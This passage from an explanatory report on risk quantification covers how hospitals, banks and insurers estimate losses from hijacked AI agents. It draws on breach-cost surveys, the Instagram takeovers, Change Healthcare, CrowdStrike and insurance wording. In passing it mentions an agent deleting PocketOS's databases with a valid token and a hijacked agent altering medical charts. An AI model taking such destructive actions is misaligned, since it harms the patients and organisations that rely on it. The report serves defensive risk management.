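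The analyst can divide the frequency into how often attackers try and how often an attempt works, using the measured hijack rates to estimate the second. The cost also has two parts. The hospital pays directly for investigation and repairs, and other people's reactions may then lead to fines, lawsuits and lost patients.

FAIR usually involves a Monte Carlo simulation, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range of values, with some more likely than others. A computer then picks a value for each input at random, calculates the loss for one simulated year and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the simulated years by loss shows how large the losses are in the worst ones.

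Suppose the hospital stops nine hijackings in ten within six hours, but takes 44 days to stop the tenth. Of 10,000 simulated years, about 9,800 would have no loss, 180 would have a loss of $3.6 million and 20 would have a loss of $80 million. The average loss is $224,800 a year, and 71% of it comes from those 20 years. A hospital that could survive losing $3.6 million but not $80 million should give more weight to the one-in-500 chance of ruin each year than to the average.

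The simulation can't correct a bad guess. If the true chance of a hijacking is 20% and the analyst enters 2%, running a million simulated years instead of 10,000 will make the result more precise, but it will still be wrong.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how analysts can estimate risk when there is little historical data. The researchers and four cybersecurity experts chose nine attack scenarios. For each, the researchers first estimated the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases, reports on real attackers and expert review. They then estimated how much AI would change each part of the scenario, using evidence such as models' benchmark scores, and combined the estimates in a simulation.

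That study is about criminals who use AI, but a hospital could do something similar for its own agents. It could start with what thefts through clerks' stolen passwords have cost, then consider how a hijacked agent would differ. The starting figure would come from real incidents, and although the comparison would still rest on judgement, other people could see and dispute each assumption.

Even a good estimate based on past incidents can quickly become obsolete, because attackers adapt to new defences and a new AI model can change the success rate of hijacking within months. A simulation of one institution also leaves out attacks that spread between institutions. Adding up 100 banks' separate estimates gives the right average loss but, as in the earlier example of a shared supplier, greatly underestimates the loss in the worst year. Researchers have extended FAIR with Bayesian networks, which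 can represent how one event depends on another, but somebody still has to find out which banks share the supplier.

### Checking reach against the Instagram takeovers

Meta's support tool is a rare case where an agent's reach can be compared with a real outcome. The 20,225 people in the Maine Attorney General's listing equate to an average of no more than about 460 accounts a day.

Meta has not published how many accounts the tool could serve, but Instagram has about three billion monthly users. If the tool could reset passwords for just 1% of them, it could reach 30 million accounts. Thieves got into less than 0.1% of those, so an estimate based on reach alone would have been more than a thousand times too high.

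Many of the thieves wanted particular usernames, and for most of the period only a few people seem to have known the method. The number of thieves and what they wanted therefore limited the damage, and the tool could probably have worked much faster. A program that requested resets all day might have come far closer to the tool's full capacity.

There may also have been a rush at the end, when word of the method spread on Telegram, that the daily average doesn't show. If half the takeovers happened in the last two days, the rate would have been about 240 a day for six weeks and 5,000 a day after that. If Meta had then taken another week to act, about 3,200 more accounts would have been stolen at the average rate, or 35,000 at the final rate. Estimates based on a past incident should therefore use the rate when the attack becomes widely known, if anyone recorded it.

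At $200 an account, the takeovers would have cost Meta about $4 million. But according to Maine's listing, Meta did not offer affected users identity theft protection, an expense that surveys of breach costs include. Much of the harm fell on the users and would not appear in Meta's costs.

### What a stolen record costs

The $200 in the billing example is invented, but it is similar to published figures. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports a cost of $166 for each customer's record in IBM's 2025 study, apparently for breaches involving AI tools that staff used without approval. Dividing a total cost by the number of records gives a figure that is a poor estimate for most breaches, although it can be applied to any of them.

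Many of the costs of a breach barely depend on how many records a thief takes. A hospital needs investigators, lawyers and somebody to write to the regulator whether it loses 120 records or 18,000. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average cost of $4.44 million and covers breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. A breach with that average cost would cost $1,500 a record at the bottom of the range and $39 at the top.

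IBM excludes very small and very large breaches, and it warns against using its cost per record for breaches of millions of records. Its earlier figures show that the average can greatly overstate the cost of such breaches. According to TechSpot's *Mega data breaches are riddled with hidden fees*, the 2018 study gave an average of $148 a record. At that rate, losing 50 million records would cost $7.4 billion, but the study's separate estimate was $350 million, or $7 a record. For one million records, it was nearly $40 million, or about $40 a record.

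These problems affect both estimates in the billing example. If $300,000 of the $3.6 million loss is a fixed cost, the theft of 120 records under the cap would cost about $322,000, over 13 times the original estimate of $24,000. The $80 million estimate for all 400,000 records is probably too high, since it is twice IBM's 2018 estimate for a million records. The cap still reduces the loss a great deal, but by much less than first calculated.

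A single price per record is unreliable even within the range IBM covers. Cyentia's *Exaggeration per record* tested it on incidents from roughly the past 15 years and found about a 74% chance that the estimate would be wrong by 100% or more, and a 37% chance that it would be wrong by around a factor of ten. Cyentia, which sells analysis of this kind, recommends giving at least the median loss and an extreme value, such as the loss that only 5% of incidents exceed.

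### What IBM's survey can support

IBM's 2026 report puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. Baker Donelson gives averages of $6.64 million in healthcare and $6.29 million in finance. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average cost of $5.89 million for incidents in which attackers used prompt injection on an organisation's AI. This is the closest published estimate of the cost of a hijacked agent, although it also covers chatbots and other AI applications that can't act by themselves.

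These figures are weak evidence of what a breach would cost a particular hospital or bank. IBM recruits organisations that have had a breach and are willing to discuss it, so they aren't a random sample. In 2025, interviewees estimated each category of cost by marking a point on a number line instead of giving a figure from the accounts. Only about 12 of that year's 600 organisations (2%) were in healthcare. Baker Donelson reports that healthcare's average cost fell by 10.5% in 2026, but with so few healthcare organisations, the fall could be due to different ones taking part.

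The prompt injection figure must also come from a small sample. Roughly a fifth of the 602 organisations in the 2026 study, about 126, reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and prompt injection was only one of several types.

IBM also sells the security products that its reports recommend. Its best-known finding about AI is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. This is weaker evidence for limiting agents' permissions than it seems, because only 40% of all the organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data. Most of those whose breaches did not involve AI may therefore have lacked them too. The difference between the two groups may still be real, but it is smaller than the 92% suggests, and the study has no comparison group of organisations that avoided a breach.

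In the survey, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, only 31% more than the $4.32 million average for shorter ones. This conflicts with the formula, because slow discovery would be far more expensive if losses grew steadily with T. Thieves may take most of what they want early on, or fixed costs may make up most of the total. The survey doesn't establish how much a given hospital would save by responding faster, because breaches that take longer to find may also be more complicated.

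### Two disasters that involved no agents

Real costs can be far from such averages, as the largest recent losses in healthcare and computing show. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. The remote access portal they used did not require a second proof of identity. They spent nine days inside before encrypting the systems and demanding a ransom.

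The Change Healthcare breach affected about 192.7 million people, according to the US health department's list of breaches. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the company, reported a total cost of $3.09 billion for 2024, or about $16 per person. An estimate based on $200 per person would have been $38.5 billion.

Even $3.09 billion leaves out most of the losses outside the company. While its systems were down, hospitals and doctors could not send claims or get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. A count of stolen records would not have predicted this harm, which came from losing a service that many hospitals shared.

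On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage involved no theft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so the update disabled more than 100,000 machines a minute on average. Withdrawing it did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many had to be fixed by hand, and some companies took days to recover.

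There is no official figure for the total loss. The insurance company Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. Healthcare accounted for $1.94 billion of that and banking for $1.15 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses. The company sells outage insurance, so it has an interest in the subject, but its estimate also leaves out all smaller companies and most of the world outside the United States.

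The two cases suggest which scenarios an institution should include in its estimates, but they don't show how likely a hijacked agent is to cause losses on this scale. An agent that controls a shared service, or that can push changes to many computers, could cause a very expensive outage without disclosing any records. An estimate based on the cost of data breaches would put that loss at zero.

### How insurers price and exclude these losses

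Insurers have the most practical reason to estimate these losses, but they find it difficult. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, blames thin records of what agents did and why, and agents that may behave differently when given the same task twice. Insurers also have few past claims to work from. If an insurer knew only that the hospital's yearly chance of a hijacking was between 0.2% and 20%, the premium needed to cover a $3.6 million loss could range from $7,200 to $720,000, before expenses and profit.

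Underwriters can at least ask about the agent's permissions. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that the risk modelling company CyberCube highlights whether agents follow least privilege and whether anything checks their actions beforehand. Both questions concern the possible size of a loss, which an insurer can judge better than how often losses will happen.

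Many insurance policies drafted before agents existed neither include nor exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to what happened about 20 years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary property policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest exclusion, which the law firm Fenwick also explains, applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. It defines generative AI broadly enough to cover the language model in almost any agent.

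Cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The insurer QBE says its cyber policy covers the losses if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives said the industry was discussing exclusions for failures that hit many organisations at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

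It is hard to decide what counts as a cyber incident. Most policies require a security event, such as a thief gaining unauthorised access to a system. PocketOS's agent deleted the databases with a valid token and no attacker involved, so a typical policy might not pay. A hijacking fits the requirement better because there is an attacker, but the attacker may never have logged in to anything. A hospital and its insurer could disagree about whether anyone gained unauthorised access, much as a bank and its customer could disagree about whether a transfer was authorised.

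Even a policy that covers AI may pay only part of the loss. Life Insurance International, citing a Financial Times report, describes draft wording from QBE and Beazley that would cap payouts for certain AI losses at roughly 10% of the policy's value. Under a $5 million policy with a 10% cap, the hospital would recover at most $500,000 of its $3.6 million loss. Beazley said the wording was still in development and not in any active policy. QBE said it was adding protection for new risks, not narrowing its main cover.

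Companies can also buy separate policies for AI liability. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several start-ups among the sellers, with coverage limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Prices vary partly because the customers do, so the range doesn't show that insurers have worked out how to estimate the risk.

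A company may need several insurance policies and still be unsure which one applies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL described four ways AI could cause a loss: payment fraud using a faked voice or video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI supplier. AXA XL said each involves different policies but did not specify which.

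Insurers worry most about a single failure that affects many institutions at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. If each of those claims cost as much as the invented hospital's, they would total $36 billion. That is more than twice the size of the global cyber insurance market in 2025, which Munich Re puts at nearly $15 billion. An institution that relies on insurance to cover its worst case may therefore find that its insurer has excluded losses of this kind.

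### Harms that resist a money figure

Governments put a price on risks to life. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.7 million per statistical life in 2024 to decide whether safety measures were worth their cost. A hospital could use the same figure to estimate the harm from a hijacked agent. If the agent altered 120 charts instead of copying them, and one altered chart in 10,000 led to a death, the expected harm would be about $164,000, nearly seven times the $24,000 estimated for stealing the same number of records.

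Nobody knows how many altered charts lead to a death. The number depends on which entries the agent changes. A deleted penicillin allergy is far more dangerous than a wrong postcode, and an attacker could deliberately choose the dangerous entries. The official figure is also meant for small risks spread over many people. It doesn't measure what a particular patient's death means to their family, or what a court would award.

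The harm from exposing a diagnosis is hard to price because much of it can be non-financial. A patient whose employer learns of a psychiatric illness may lose a job, or may lose nothing measurable and still be distressed for years. The hospital's accounts will show only what it spends on letters, lawyers and any compensation. Similarly, someone wrongly locked out of an account may lose family photographs that have no market value.

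A hospital can report these harms in units other than dollars, such as the number of charts an agent could alter before anyone noticed and the number of patients doctors would treat from those charts in the meantime. It can also set limits without estimating the harm in dollars. For instance, it could bar agents from deleting an allergy from a chart unless a pharmacist has confirmed the change, a rule worth having whether the expected annual loss is $480 or $72,000.
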